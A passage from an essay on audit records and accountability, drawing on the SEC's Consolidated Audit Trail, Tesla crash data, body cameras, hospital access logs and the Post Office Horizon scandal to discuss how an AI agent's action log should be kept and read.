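At about 2:40 pm on 6 May 2010, futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 5% in five minutes. While they were recovering, hundreds of individual shares and funds briefly traded at a penny or less. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, tried to find the cause of what became known as the flash crash.

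The futures traded on a single market, so another regulator collected their data in a few weeks. Shares traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats, and a dedicated SEC team took three months to get the orders into one database. Even then, the team mostly analyzed the trading minute by minute, because the firms supplying the data warned that nobody could reconstruct it to the millisecond.

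The combined data showed that buyers left the futures market first and the stock market afterwards. In the futures market, their outstanding orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000. To learn why buyers left, SEC staff had to interview the traders, holding up to four long interviews a day. Traders said they had pulled back partly because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. The staff had expected to hear about exchange rules that slowed trading.

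Berman said he could have given his speech a few months earlier if a single audit trail had already been in place. The SEC had proposed one, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), three weeks after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that exchanges and brokers report to the system when they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the system links these identifiers into a chain under one number. An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so it can't reveal *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders and then cancels them to mislead others. For the same reason, an AI agent's record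 needs to include the actions that didn't go ahead.

Regulators receive the final, corrected links five days after a trade, so the CAT is purely a tool for later investigation. Its records are also easier to produce than lineage records, since an order has a few standard events and the CAT doesn't record why a trader placed the order.

### What the audit trail cost

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. The main reason, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) of 27 March, was growth in trading. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events. The order gives the yearly cloud computing bills, from which the cost per event follows:

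| Year | Events | Cloud bill | Cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

At the 2024 rate, the refund shop's 44 million events a year would cost about $39. The shop wouldn't get the CAT's bulk discounts, but even at 100 times the price it could afford the storage. Building the system is a separate expense, which Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* put at over $500 million for the CAT.

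Much of the later saving came from doing less with the least useful records. Options trading firms continually post and revise the prices they offer, and the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Since December 2024, the CAT no longer has to link these firms' quotes into order histories, and it can move older working files to cheaper storage. The exchanges expected these changes to save about $30 million in the first year. Their CAT budget for 2026 was about $156 million.

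Other proposals would only have shifted the cost to someone else. The exchanges drafted a plan to save $70–90 million a year, but dropped it after brokers' representatives objected that parts of it would raise brokers' compliance costs. The version that went to the SEC was estimated to save $55–73 million. A shop could shift costs in the same way if it cut its log and left the courier and the payment service to answer more questions by hand.

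### What regulators did with it, and who paid

The CAT has helped regulators catch people. In December 2022 the SEC (2022) charged an employee of a large asset manager and an associate with *front-running*, or trading ahead of a large order that will move the price. The employee allegedly told the associate about upcoming trades, and the two made at least $47 million over several years. SEC staff used the CAT to find the suspicious trades and work out how the associate had profited. In another case that began with CAT records, the SEC required a trader named Stevenson, for four years, to show a broker its order against him before opening or using an account there.

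These consequences make the CAT a better example of accountability than most AI logs. But the two cases don't show how many schemes the SEC would have found with its older data. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking the public whether the CAT was necessary for its work or whether other sources would be enough.

The arguments over the CAT have mostly been about who controls it and who pays. The exchanges run it, and each has one vote. FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, also has a vote, and it complained that four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the 27. Brokers help pay for the system but have only an advisory role.

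In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (16 March 2026), the court found that the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, and hadn't used the system's actual costs in its analysis. The replacement splits the bill equally among the exchanges, the buyers' brokers and the sellers' brokers. It stops exchanges from passing their share directly to their members and ends the brokers' fees after March 2028. Opponents challenged the new arrangement in the same court within days.

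The other dispute was over privacy. The original plan was to record customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC let the exchanges drop these in stages, the last in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades under a code, but they have to ask a broker for the name. This is a sensible compromise for an agent's log too, because an investigator looking for a pattern rarely needs to know who the customers are.

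On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that Congress would fund the system and that the plan aims to cut annual operating costs by more than $100 million. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment (*SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, Legis1, 2026). If the plan goes ahead, the SEC will have to find the money to store the data it requires firms to report. That should discourage it from collecting data it doesn't use, although Congress could also give it too little money.

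### Cars

A car with driver assistance is closer to a supervised agent, because software acts while a person is supposed to watch and step in. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and seat-belt data around a crash. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. US rules specify what a recorder must store but don't require carmakers to fit one.

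These recorders were designed for human drivers. They may show that the car didn't brake, but not what its software had detected. A United Nations rule for cars that can keep to their lane without constant supervision requires an additional log of when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. This log helps establish whether the person or the software was driving, but the detailed camera and sensor data usually stay with the manufacturer.

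The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on data of this kind. On 25 April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

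The plaintiffs' lawyers asked Tesla for the data the car had saved about the crash, and Tesla said it didn't have it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car. The data showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla shortly after the crash, and Tesla later found that copy on its own servers. Tesla's lawyers told the court that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything.

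The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacle but hadn't warned the driver, and that it was running on a road it wasn't designed for. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he was speeding, he wasn't looking at the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla said no car available then or since would have prevented the crash.

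In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report on the appeal. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that large awards discourage useful innovation, and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit applies to Tesla's share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

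Jurors don't publish their reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced them. It clearly helped both sides describe the crash, and a verdict that split the blame is consistent with that. Worryingly, to get and use the data, the plaintiffs needed the wrecked car, an expert who could read the chip and a court that could question Tesla about what they found. A customer disputing a €48 refund has no such expert or court, and the agent leaves no physical evidence to examine.

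### Police body cameras

Records might also make people behave better because they know someone could check. Body cameras are the best-studied case. They record people, so the results apply more to the clerks and managers around an AI agent than to the agent itself.

Early results were encouraging. In Rialto, a small city in California, researchers randomly assigned police shifts to work with or without cameras for a year from 2012. Officers used force about half as often on camera shifts, and complaints across the department fell by about 90% from the year before. But the department had only 54 patrol officers and few incidents, and the fall in complaints was not measured between shifts with and without cameras.

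The trial in Washington, D.C., was far larger. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 2,224 officers to groups with or without cameras. They found very small effects on use of force and complaints, none statistically significant. Arrests and court outcomes hardly changed either.

Cameras may still have had some effect. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, which would make the two groups more alike. The force figures also came from officers' own reports, and officers with cameras may report a larger share of incidents. Still, with more than 2,000 officers, an effect as large as the one in Rialto should have been visible.

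Later reviews differ somewhat. Lum and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints fell, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether officers had behaved better or people had become less willing to complain. Williams and colleagues (2021) estimated that complaints fell by about 17% and the use of force by nearly 10%.

Control over the camera may explain part of the variation. In trials that Ariel and colleagues reported in 2016, use of force was 37% lower than in the control group if officers kept their cameras on as instructed, and 71% higher if they chose when to record. The officers weren't randomly assigned to follow the instructions, so those who ignored them may have differed in other ways or had more violent shifts. The result is still a reason to be wary of any record that its subject can switch off. An agent's harness normally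 writes the agent's log, so it has the same control over what gets recorded.

### Hospital records

Hospitals log which employees open which patients' files, because staff sometimes look up neighbours, relatives or celebrities. These logs come closest to separating the effect of recording access from the effect of somebody reading the logs.

Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied 444 employees at a large US academic medical centre whom monitoring software had flagged for opening a patient's file without authorization. About half received an email that night pointing out what they had done, and the others received nothing. Of the 219 employees who got the email, 4 (2%) opened a file without authorization again, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who didn't get it.

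The hospital logged everyone's access the same way, so logging can't account for the difference. The journal classed the study as a non-randomised trial, so the groups may not have been perfectly matched, but other differences between them can't easily explain a gap between 2% and 40%. The email cost almost nothing and didn't punish anyone, but it told employees that a person or software was reading the log.

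Even a complete log can be useless if nobody checks it. In 2018 the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, discovered that dozens of its employees had opened the file of a Dutch television personality without good reason. The hospital had logged each visit, but the Dutch data protection authority fined it €460,000 the next year, partly because it hadn't checked its logs regularly enough. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000.

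A patient can also lose a legal claim because the log lacks detail. In *I v. Finland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008, a nurse with HIV suspected that her hospital colleagues had read her patient file. The system kept only the five most recent consultations and named the department rather than the person. The Finnish courts rejected her claim because she couldn't prove that anyone had read the file. The European court held that she shouldn't have had to prove this, because the hospital had chosen a system that made proof impossible, and that Finland had failed to protect her privacy.

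Opening a file is much simpler than deciding a refund, and software can often tell when an employee had no reason to open it. To warn about a bad refund, software would first need a way to recognise one. That is possible for the expired policy in run 7F31, because the record included its end date.

### The Post Office

All of these examples rest on the assumption that the record is roughly right. In the UK, the Post Office prosecuted people for years on the basis of inaccurate records.

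From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's UK arm. Independent shopkeepers called subpostmasters ran most of these branches and had to cover any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office, which was the supposed victim, also investigated the cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself.

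This is the closest parallel to a company using an AI agent's log against a customer, a clerk or a courier's driver. The records were so hard to challenge for two reasons.

One was the legal presumption that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A 1984 law had required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 because it was awkward to meet and seemed to serve little purpose, and courts in England and Wales went back to the presumption. A subpostmaster who said that Horizon was wrong therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault.

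The other was access to the evidence, which was in Fujitsu's detailed audit data and its lists of known errors. The Post Office could request audit data, though its contract limited how many requests it could make without paying extra, and it often didn't obtain the data even when a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall. The subpostmasters had to show a fault but couldn't look for one, because they could see only ordinary branch reports.

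Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, over a shortfall of about £74,000. She always denied theft. She first blamed the losses on thefts by her staff, and later on Horizon. Around the time of her trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a fault that had produced wrong balances at dozens of other branches. Her defence didn't get the note of that meeting, which included a warning that the fault could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data.

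The presumption is defensible in itself, because many sound cases would collapse if a prosecutor had to prove that every till, phone and speed camera was working. It does harm when one side holds all the evidence that could rebut it, as is also usually the case with an AI agent.

Tamper-evident storage wouldn't have helped much. Fujitsu ran integrity checks on its archived audit data, but these couldn't show that the software had calculated the balance correctly. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

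A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters forced the Post Office to disclose Fujitsu's internal error logs. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had faults that could cause false shortfalls, and that its earlier version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the rest by law. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. Detailed records eventually helped the people they had been used against, but only after a court made the Post Office disclose them.

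### Who has to read the record?

These cases differ in who holds the record, who else can see it, who has to read it, and what happens when someone finds a problem in it.

| Record | Holder | Others with access | Who had to read it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The exchanges' joint company | The SEC | Regulators, as part of their job | Charges and trading restrictions |
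| Tesla crash data | Tesla, with a copy in the car | The plaintiffs, after an expert recovered it | Nobody, until the lawsuit | Damages, under appeal |
| Washington body cameras | The police | Investigators and courts, in some cases | Mostly nobody, unless there was an incident | No measurable change in behaviour |
| Hospital log with emails | The hospital | The employee, through the warning | Monitoring software, every day | Almost no repeat offences |
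| Horizon audit data | Fujitsu | The Post Office, on request | Nobody, even in disputed cases | Wrongful convictions |

The evidence is strongest for having someone read the record. In the hospital study, both groups had the same log and the same holder, and only the response differed. The body-camera trial is consistent with this, since most footage goes unwatched, but it didn't compare watched with unwatched footage.

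The evidence on access comes from lawsuits, which are a biased sample. The public learned about the Tesla data and the Horizon error logs because the plaintiffs eventually got them. When nobody gets the data, there is usually no case to study, so problems with access could be more common than these examples suggest.

A right to see the record protects outsiders if it doesn't depend on the holder's goodwill. Whether the holder is a separate company matters less than one might expect. Fujitsu was independent of the Post Office, but the Post Office was its customer and both had a reason to defend Horizon. The exchanges hold trading data that can incriminate their own members, and this works because the SEC can look at the data without asking them.

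The refund shop is in much the same position as the Post Office. It holds the record of run 7F31, it decided the refund was wrong, and it wants the customer's money. Before it asks for the €48, it should give the customer the courier's reply, both versions of the policy and a list of any known faults in the agent. If the customer then says the signature is false, the shop should have to check with the courier before relying on its own log.
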